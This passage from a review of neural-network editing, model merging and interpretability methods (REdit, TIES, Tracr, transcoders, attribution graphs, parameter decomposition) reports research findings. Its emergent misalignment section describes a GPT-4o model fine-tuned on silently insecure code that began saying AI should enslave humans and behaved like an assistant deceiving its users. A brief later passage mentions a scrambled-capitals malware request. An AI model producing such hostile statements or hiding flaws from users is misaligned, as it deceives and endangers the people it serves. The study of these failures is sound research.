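Two safeguards protect what the model can already do. One penalises changes to its predictions on puzzles it gets right, and the other removes part of any update that would, to a first approximation, alter its loss on the current puzzles, much as AlphaEdit's projection does for facts. REdit also takes several trial steps on different comparisons and moves the weights towards the average result, so the reshaping carries over to new patterns. It then makes the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trainable matrix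 to the existing weights.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on three levels of difficulty. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Generality: easy | Medium | Hard | Locality: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7 | 53.2 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| LoRA alone | 63.8 | 58.4 | 50.1 | 84.9 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
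| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 87.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| REdit, then LoRA | 74.1 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

On the easy puzzles, REdit improves generality by 10.3 points and locality by 9.4 over the same edit without reshaping. The advantage shrinks as the puzzles get harder. At the hardest level, REdit's lead over AlphaEdit in generality is within the margin of error, and ROME is slightly better on locality. But ROME succeeds less often on the puzzles it is supposed to correct, perhaps because it edits one middle layer and reasoning depends on more of the network.

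When Lei and colleagues reshaped the model using between 20 and 80 per cent of the patterns, edits to the remaining, unseen patterns still had better generality and locality than edits without reshaping. REdit also did well on generated school mathematics problems. On questions about dates, it achieved 57.6 per cent generality and 90.7 per cent locality, compared with 44.2 and 87.6 per cent for LoRA alone. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, REdit again improved generality at all three levels of difficulty, but on the hardest puzzles its locality was only 0.3 points higher than with LoRA alone.

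After reshaping, circuits for the same pattern were closer together and those for different patterns were further apart, and the spread of edits changed accordingly. This is evidence that the distances affect how edits spread, but doesn't prove it. Reshaping made the model slightly more accurate before any edit, especially on easy puzzles, so some of the gain in generality doesn't come from better editing. When Lei and colleagues tested versions of REdit without each safeguard and without the averaging over trial steps, locality on the easy puzzles fell from 94.3 to between 89.5 and 90.7 per cent. None of these versions left out the loss term that separates the circuits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that separation rather than from the extra training and the safeguards.

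### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it forget other tasks, and can also give it new behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. The resulting model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code with hostile or dangerous statements, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

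In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the user had requested insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples showed almost none of the broader hostility, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The two sets of examples differ in what the assistant's behaviour implies about its intentions, so the spread looks more like generalisation than accidental damage. The model trained on the original examples seems to have learned to behave like an assistant that would deceive its users, although the examples only required it to write bad code.

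Two studies from the same year looked for the cause inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI team used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features associated with misaligned characters, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They computed a direction from one fine-tuned model by taking the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction from other models fine-tuned on different harmful data greatly reduced misalignment in those too.

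Both studies show that a shared direction in the activations affects misaligned answers on many subjects. But neither shows that writing insecure code and giving hostile answers depend on the same circuit, so shared circuits are still only a suspected cause of emergent misalignment. Many components can write to one direction in the residual stream, and fine-tuning may have strengthened this direction through components that the original model doesn't use for writing code. To establish a shared circuit, researchers would have to trace the circuits for both behaviours in the original model and test whether their overlap predicts how far the effects of training spread, as Lei and colleagues did for logic puzzles.

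## Can a circuit be added to a network or moved between networks?

Researchers have added circuits to trained networks and moved circuits between networks, but mostly when the additions were very small or the networks started as copies of each other. Doing this is hard because a new circuit has to read its inputs from the directions the host network uses for them and write its output where later components will read it. Those directions differ from one training run to the next. The new circuit also has to avoid disrupting the circuits that already use the same neurons and directions.

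### Why a copied circuit doesn't fit

Suppose network A represents "cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "car" by (0, 1), while network B, trained on the same pictures from different random weights, represents "cat" by (0, 1) and "car" by (1, 0). A circuit copied from A into B outputs (1, 0) when it detects a cat, which B's later layers process as "car". The copied circuit works only if its two coordinates are swapped first. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, their features may not line up with the coordinates, and nobody has a list of which directions in one network match which in the other.

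If we reorder the neurons in a layer and move their weights with them, the network's outputs stay the same, so training doesn't favor one order over another. The number of possible orders for a layer of 3,072 neurons, the size of each MLP block in GPT-2 small, has more than 9,000 digits.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which blending the weights of two networks with no shared training history made accuracy collapse. Other teams reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before blending the weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often don't need this reordering, because they start with the same directions. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), calls this shared starting point perhaps the most critical condition for combining models.

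### Catastrophic interference

Adding a skill by further training avoids the problem of matching directions, but it can destroy skills the network already has. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2, and after one round it could no longer answer the old ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

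Their other experiment copied a study of human memory in which people learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people could still recall half of the first list, but the network could recall almost none of it. The network learned both lists easily when it was trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden neurons, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights, but nothing reduced the forgetting enough. They called this forgetting catastrophic interference.

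The cause is the shared weight described earlier, for which task A needs *w* = 3 and task B needs *w* = 1. Training on A alone brings *w* to 3. If training then continues on B alone, the data no longer includes examples from A, so gradient descent moves *w* all the way to 1 and A's loss rises from 0 to 4.

Replay is one remedy: the developer mixes old examples, or generated imitations of them, into the new training data. Another is to protect the weights that matter most to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for changing each weight in proportion to its estimated importance. If *w* has an importance of 9, training on B minimises

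(*w* − 1)² + 9(*w* − 3)²

which is lowest at *w* = 2.8, where training also settled when nine in ten examples came from A. Either remedy can therefore save A, but B's loss stays at 3.24 as long as the two tasks have only this weight between them.

Adding separate weights for the new task avoids the compromise. In the earlier example, B can still reach zero loss through its own weight while *w* stays frozen at 3.

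Protection, replay and separate weights all have limits in recent work. AlphaEdit's projection, a form of protection, failed in an 8-billion-parameter model after thousands of edits. Huang and colleagues' narrow networks forgot a rare task when batches of it were far apart, so small networks probably need frequent replay. Separate weights do better. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, for each of 824 questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong. With the matching adapter loaded, the model answered 639 of them (78 per cent) correctly. The original weights stay frozen, so unloading the adapter restores the old model exactly. But each adapter helps only while it is loaded, and someone has to know which one to load.

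### Merging models with task vectors

Model merging tries to put several such skills into one set of weights without further training. The standard method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which gives a "task vector", and add the task vectors for several skills to the base model:

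task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

merged weights = base weights + *λ* × (sum of the task vectors)

The factor *λ* sets the strength. With *n* models, *λ* = 1/*n* gives the plain average of their weights.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Adding two of the resulting task vectors to the original model kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy. Adding all eight kept 91.2 per cent at best. Subtracting a task vector can also largely remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This cut its toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little damage to its predictions on ordinary text.

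Most pairs of task vectors were nearly at right angles, but individual weights can still conflict. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, and one task changes it by +0.4 and another by −0.4. Adding or averaging the changes gives zero, so the merged model keeps the old weight and loses both changes. Averaging can also weaken a change that doesn't conflict with any other. If only one of four models changes a weight by +0.4, the average change is +0.1.

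Yadav and colleagues designed their method, TIES, for both problems:

1. Keep the largest 20 per cent of each model's changes and reset the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros.

If three tasks change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.4, the plain average is 0.07. TIES gives 0.3, which is closer to what two of the tasks need but moves the weight in the wrong direction for the third. If the changes are +0.4 and −0.4, they sum to zero and there is no majority sign for TIES to use.

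With tuned settings, TIES averaged 73.6 per cent accuracy on a set of image tasks, compared with 70.1 per cent for adding task vectors. The separate models averaged 90.5 per cent, and a single model trained on all the tasks reached 88.9 per cent. One set of weights can therefore do all these tasks well, but neither merging method produced one that did.

### When merging succeeds

Merging many models often fails badly. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested five merging methods on language models with 300 million to 14 billion parameters. Merging eight fine-tuned versions of a model reduced their accuracy by 13 to 66 per cent on average, depending on the model and the method. They also merged 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. Only one group stayed within 10 per cent of the original performance,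 and in about two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30 per cent.

The same tasks tended to fail whichever merging method Cao and colleagues used. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 97.1 to 95.1 per cent, but accuracy on a test of what a pronoun refers to fell from 84.5 to 12.7 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the pronoun test, which has two possible answers, so the merged model must have been giving systematically wrong or unusable answers. The low score therefore doesn't show that it had lost the skill.

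Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B models to see what predicts failure. For four of the five merging methods, the distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs predicted it. The share of weights with opposite signs did not predict failure, nor did three other measures of conflict between weights, though with only 28 pairs the study could have missed a modest effect. The pronoun model's activations were far from those of nearly all the other models, and it merged badly, so it may account for much of the correlation.

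Still, it makes sense that we learn little from counting conflicts. Yadav and colleagues found that a model keeps almost all of its performance with only the largest 20 per cent of its changes, so most of the remaining 80 per cent can presumably conflict without doing harm. Conflicts like the one between +0.4 and −0.4 do happen in real merges, but they matter only for weights that the tasks depend on.

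Researchers also disagree about whether some updates are easier to merge than others. Rahamim and colleagues merged each of their adapters with many random sets of others. The adapters that worked best after merging were those trained on facts the base model was already close to getting right, while the size of the weight change hardly mattered. Adapters that kept working in every random merge also kept working with partners chosen because they usually merged badly, so the researchers concluded that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself. This is a weak test, because they had selected those adapters for working with random partners.

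In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 190 pairs of CLIP models and reached the opposite conclusion. The properties that predicted a good merge depended on the merging method and the partner model, though similar gradient directions were the most consistent predictor. Both results may hold, because an adapter that teaches one fact about one person rarely affects the same inputs as the adapters it is merged with, whereas the 20 image tasks share many visual features.

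It also helps if the models have not moved far from the base. Suppose an output is *g* × *w*, and both weights start at 1. If one task adds *a* to *g* and another adds *b* to *w*, the merged output is

(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*

The last term is an interaction that was absent during training on either task. When *a* and *b* are both 0.1, it is 0.01, a tenth of either task's own effect, but when both are 1, it is as large as either effect. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging fully trained models gave no better results than merging models that had gone through their data only once.

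When the interactions are small, each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task without affecting the others. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this "weight disentanglement" and argue that it is why task vectors can be added. They strengthened the disentanglement by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, which has no terms like *ab*. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes a similar pattern in the activations, where a merged model's features are roughly the sum of the two separate models' features.

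### Combining circuits within a network

Merging moves every changed weight at once, whether or not it belongs to an identified circuit. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) combined identified circuits instead in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols and found a circuit for each operation. They treated each circuit as a list of activations to keep, and set all the others to their averages. To combine two circuits, they kept every activation on either list.

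Some combinations could do things that neither circuit could do alone. The "repeat" circuit writes a string twice, and the "reverse" circuit writes it backwards. Together they got 78 per cent right on "echo", which writes the string and then its last symbol again. The "swap" circuit exchanges the first and last symbols. Combined with the "reverse" circuit, it got 33 per cent right on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end.

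But combining circuits also reduced accuracy. The reverse circuit alone was 96 per cent accurate at reversing strings. Combined with the swap circuit, which scored 27 per cent on that task, it was only 45 per cent accurate. The full network contains both circuits and reverses strings correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, so other components must normally keep the two from interfering with each other.

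The full network could also echo strings. Keeping two lists of activations switches more of that network back on, so the combined circuit recovered a skill the network already had. The circuits also stayed in the network where they formed, where all the directions already matched.

### Compiling a program into weights

Someone who builds the whole network can choose directions that match from the start. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. The compiler builds a block for each operation and reserves directions in the residual stream for each variable throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable.

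One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", an MLP block marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the average. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets match.

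A compiled network reserves separate directions for each variable, which prevents interference between them but requires many dimensions. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, the resulting models dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones into superposition. Compiled models also leave out the normalisation step that ordinary transformers use. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. Their models are most useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers already know which circuits the methods should find.

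### Writing a circuit into a trained model

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added small circuits by hand to an already trained language model. He used his own model, which had the same basic design as GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

His simplest addition makes the model say token B after token A. He picks the neuron that is least active on ordinary text and overwrites its weights. Its new input weights match the average state of the stream when A is the current token, and its new output weights point in the direction that raises B's logit. He doesn't need gradient descent, but he has to run the model on sample text to measure the average state. In his main example, B rose from 578th to first among the possible next tokens when it was predicted after A. Elsewhere its rank barely changed, from 778th to 782nd. The model's loss on new text rose by a quarter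 of one per cent.

Oskin reports that using a rank-one edit to bring B into the top ten raised the loss about 40 times as much. For that comparison, he replaced the optimised value in ROME with a simpler one. The task was also much easier than changing a fact, since the neuron responds to a single token and nothing else has to follow from the change. Attention heads were harder to edit because they mix information from several positions, which dilutes the new signal.

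Oskin added a direction to the stream at various layers and measured how well the resulting change at the end of the model still lined up with it. The cosine was 0.11 for directions added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11. Early additions also spread much more to other positions in the text. He therefore put his new parts in the last third of the model.

He also built a circuit with two new parts. An attention head in layer 8 detects "did" and writes a marker into the residual stream, and a neuron in layer 10 reads the marker and promotes "good". The marker is a random direction, which works because the middle layers mostly use about 170 to 195 of the 768 dimensions. "Good" rose from 920th place to third where the head was active, and fell slightly elsewhere.

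This circuit raised the loss by 0.111, much more than the single neuron did. That lowers the probability of the right next token by about 10 per cent on average (a geometric mean). Some of the increase comes from the intended effect, because "good" is usually the wrong word after "did". But if the increases added up, ten such circuits would cut the average probability to a third of its original value. In a wider test, Oskin tried to make the model promote a token only if another token had appeared earlier in the text. This worked for 54 per cent of the 24 combinations he tried, within his limit of a 10 per cent rise in loss.

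Although Oskin chose the marker's direction himself, he had to measure how it arrived at layer 10, because the layers in between respond to it. He scored each circuit by how many times higher it ranked the target where it should appear than elsewhere. The score was 5 when he measured the marker at only two positions and 72 when he used the full sample. Someone moving a circuit from another network would have to take such measurements for every direction the circuit reads, without having chosen any of them.

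### Separate and integrated additions

One way to test whether an addition is integrated is to ablate part of the host and see whether the addition stops working. Oskin did this with a neuron in layer 10 that the model had learned to use for "around". He added a signal in layer 8 along the direction that this neuron already responds to, which raised "around" from 1,116th place to 32nd. Ablating the neuron removed 90 per cent of the effect, and the average over twelve neurons was 86 per cent, so most of the effect depended on the host's own circuitry. But Oskin only changed activations while the model was running, so he had not yet made a lasting addition.

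His two-part circuit is much more separate, because it has its own reader and writer and uses a direction that the host network mostly does not. LoRA adapters are separate in another way, since only one has to be loaded at a time. Merged models are the most integrated, because all tasks use the same changed weights, and they also have the largest losses.

Integration could be worth the risk, since skills that share parts can improve each other, but the gains so far are small. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public models for task vectors that would help on four language tasks, and the best ones raised average accuracy by half a point.

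Keeping an addition separate protects the host network, but later changes to the host can still affect how the addition works. In the two-task example, a later edit to *w* would change B's output even if the weight added for B stayed the same.

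## Can a trained network be split into separate parts?

Researchers have two main ways to split a trained network into parts. One splits its activations into features, and the other splits its weights into small matrices that add up to the originals. Researchers developed both because they believed that neurons often mix unrelated things, a belief Cammarata now disputes. People can often name the parts that either method produces, but to edit the network they also need to be able to change one part and leave the others working as before.

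### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a few active features out of a large set. It calculates how active each feature is, then tries to rebuild *x* from the result:

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x′* = *Df* + *d*

Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, with length 1, and *f* lists the features' activations. Training minimises

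|*x* − *x′*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty. A larger *λ* makes the autoencoder use fewer features but copy its input less accurately. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features, such as 32.

The penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), so a red car is (1, 1). An autoencoder with a feature for each needs two activations of 1 to copy the red car perfectly, for a penalty of 2*λ*. If it instead has a "red car" feature that points along the diagonal, one activation of 1.41 gives the same perfect copy, and the penalty is only 1.41*λ*. An autoencoder with room for many features can therefore split a general feature into narrow ones, and someone who wants to remove "red"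 from the network would have to find all of them.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place but not how the network computes them. A transcoder gets closer to the computation because it imitates an MLP block. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

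They also replaced all the MLP blocks of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder that had 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, so easy predictions didn't inflate the score.

Features split in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none. Features also tended to get narrower as the transcoder got larger.

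### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoder's features to trace how a model arrives at one token on one prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the active features.
2. At each layer, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the reconstruction matches the original exactly on this prompt.
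3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, this is the earlier feature's activation times a weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group similar features by hand, then change them in the original model to see whether the effects match.

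The result is an attribution graph. By default, step 4 cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained.

For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, which lead to "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word at a time. Each reversal weakened the features for that word's letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA".

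### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The error terms are one reason for the failures. The graph doesn't explain where an error term comes from, so researchers can't trace a path back past one. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph couldn't show what had made the model refuse.

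Attention is a bigger gap, because step 1 takes the attention patterns as given. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, induction heads supply "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then output "Sally", but not how the heads found it. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the earlier "B" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

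The graph also shows only active features, although it may matter that a feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

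Each graph covers one prompt. To see how features interact in general, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the fixed weights between them. Millions of features share the residual stream, so even two that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which is pure interference. Many of the strongest connections of one feature that promotes the names of games were to unrelated features. Adjusting each weight for how often the two features are active together removed many of these connections. But the adjustment can also remove real inhibition, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

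Finally, the transcoder may compute the right output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the reconstruction used for the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences built up over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers also usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect. These experiments support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual connections.

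### A test on a known circuit

Researchers can check the method on a circuit they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

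Goodfire's team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for this one prompt. The graph contained clearly relevant features. Some of the most influential ones were active before large numbers in ordinary text. But when the team tried other starting years, the feature that contributed most to "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the year, so it could support 62 even after 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active on the "and" of "pros and cons".

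The transcoder isolated relevant parts without the earlier study's hand-designed experiments, but the results were less tidy. Some of this may come from choosing features on a single prompt, since averaging over many prompts might have removed the irrelevant ones. The feature for 11 is a particular problem for anyone trying to edit the network, because if other starting years have their own narrow features, switching this one off would hardly affect the general ability to compare years.

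### Features in random networks

A feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily something the network learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix at random but kept its original mean and variance.

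A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged from each description whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks. Several measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations were also similar. In a control where the same word got a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

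The control suggests that random networks score well because they still give each word a consistent vector, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. A feature active on the word *cat* is easy to describe and check, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. In trained networks, features were active on a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they were active on only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

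These results show that a high average score isn't enough to determine whether an autoencoder's features come from learning, though autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random network. The score is even less informative for someone editing a network, because a random network's features can score well even though it has no useful behaviour to edit.

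### Changing one feature at a time

Practical results better show whether features are useful, and they are mixed. The "toxic persona" feature affects behaviour, but Shone and Dunlap's steering results suggest that someone editing a network can often use neurons instead.

Features can be partly independent. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last-digit pathway had failed, but the pathway that estimates the size of the sum still mostly worked. However, the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, so any effect through changes in those patterns would not have shown up.

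Features are also less independent when their directions overlap and interfere with each other. More fundamentally, a feature is part of the autoencoder or transcoder rather than the model's weights. A developer can change the feature each time the model runs, but a permanent edit to the model has to change weights that many features may share.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts with the weights instead. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about the method, Lee Sharkey of Goodfire describes the first version, from early 2025, as a sort of "model unmerging". Unlike someone reversing a merge, the researchers have no record of which parts add up to the weights, so they have to work them out.

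*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements for the parts. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A small example shows how the second requirement helps to choose between different sums. Suppose a matrix passes two numbers (*x*, *y*) through unchanged. We can split it in two ways:

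- One part outputs (*x*, 0) and the other (0, *y*).
- One part outputs ((*x* + *y*)/2, (*x* + *y*)/2) and the other ((*x* − *y*)/2, (*y* − *x*)/2).

Both pairs add up to (*x*, *y*). If only one of the two numbers is ever active at a time, an input such as (3, 0) needs one part from the first pair but both parts from the second, so the method selects the first. This result depends on the data. If both numbers were active on every input, each split would always need both parts, and the second requirement couldn't distinguish them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the 2026 paper on the latest version of the method, a commenter raises this problem for circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

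Each part in the first version had as many numbers as the whole model, so the method needed too much memory for a large network. The second version, also from 2025, split each weight matrix into rank-one parts, like the edits in ROME. Each part reads from one direction and writes to another. A matrix can have more of these parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate circuits that use features in superposition.

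Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built on this with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). For every token, a second network estimates how important each part is, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a number between its importance and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a part with an importance of 0 may be weakened by any amount or removed. The model's predictions should hardly change whichever of these numbers it uses. The full objective is

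loss = *β*₁ × (change in predictions under the most harmful multipliers found)
+ *β*₂ × (change in predictions under random multipliers)
+ *β*₃ × (total importance)
+ *β*₄ × (frequency penalty)
+ *β*₅ × (size of the remainder)

The remainder is the portion of the original weights that the parts don't reproduce. The frequency penalty is higher when one part does several jobs than when separate parts do them. For a part with an importance of 1 on *n* tokens and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to *n* × log₂(1 + *n*). This expression equals 6 × log₂ 7, or 16.8, for one part that does two jobs on three tokens each. For two parts that do one job each, the total is 2 × 3 × log₂ 4, or 12.

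Testing different combinations of parts reveals those that cancel each other. If part A adds 1 to a logit and part B subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD should count both as important. Testing combinations also makes it harder to split one general mechanism into many narrow parts, because switching the unused narrow parts back on would change the output.

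### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues split all of a four-layer language model except the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. The model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small, and is the largest language model anyone has fully decomposed in this way. They allowed 38,912 parts, but training left only about 10,000 in use, and processing a typical token required 205 of them.

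When the researchers allowed from half to four times the original number of parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, but the number of transcoder features grew as more were allowed. The stable number suggests that VPD's parts reflect the network's structure more than the researchers' choice of size, although it doesn't prove that each run finds the same parts. The parts that mattered were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders.

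VPD also splits attention layers, which transcoders for MLP blocks do not. In layer 1, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together make the model attend to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced that attention. Both parts are spread over several heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only a piece of the mechanism. A clean split can show which parts circuits share, but it doesn't make the circuits separate. These two parts are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, so changing either would affect almost everything the model does.

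The decomposition is also far from exact. The model's loss is 2.71 normally and 2.94 when only the parts important for each token are switched on, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. More worryingly for anyone editing the model, removing supposedly unimportant parts can do great damage. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful removals and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

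They think a good decomposition can fail some of these searches, because in a network with many inactive circuits, an adversary can add up interference that would almost never add up by chance. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they expect better methods could achieve substantially more.

Harmful removals are worth testing because a small circuit can give the right answer while responding to an edit quite differently from the full model. In one example, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Fourteen parts were enough to predict the bracket when everything else was removed at once, but they failed when an adversary could switch other parts back on. The researchers had built a larger graph to withstand this. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs reduced the bracket's probability to 0.021 in that graph and to 0.015 in the full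 model. When only the graph's important parts were switched on, the same removal left the probability at about 1.

### An edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of the model to make it put "o" after the first character of an emoticon, as in the surprised face ":o". Colons and semicolons have many other uses, so they couldn't simply link those tokens to "o". Instead, they found six parts in layer 2 that were active mainly at the start of emoticons, chose one, and replaced the direction it writes to with the direction that promotes "o".

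The edit worked but also changed some other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA fine-tuning, which they trained to predict "o" while changing the surrounding tokens as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA did less damage than the hand edit to nearby tokens but more to the rest of the text. With 947 examples, it did less damage to both.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they looked for a task with a few parts of its own. It shows that an editor can sometimes change a behaviour by rewriting one part of the weights, which a transcoder feature doesn't allow directly. The example doesn't test what happens when an editor rewrites a part that several circuits need. VPD's training also tests only whether unneeded parts can be weakened or removed, so later layers may respond in untested ways when a part is changed to write somewhere new.

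The team nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). They haven't yet shown that parts from a larger model would be robust enough to edit. Some parts of the small model also still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

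## Can networks be trained so that their circuits stay separate?

Researchers have trained networks whose circuits are much more separate than usual, but only in small models or for one chosen skill at a time. Nothing in ordinary training keeps circuits apart, so each method changes the training process. Some methods change the task during training or penalize connections, while others control which examples can change which weights.

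### Changing goals and costly connections

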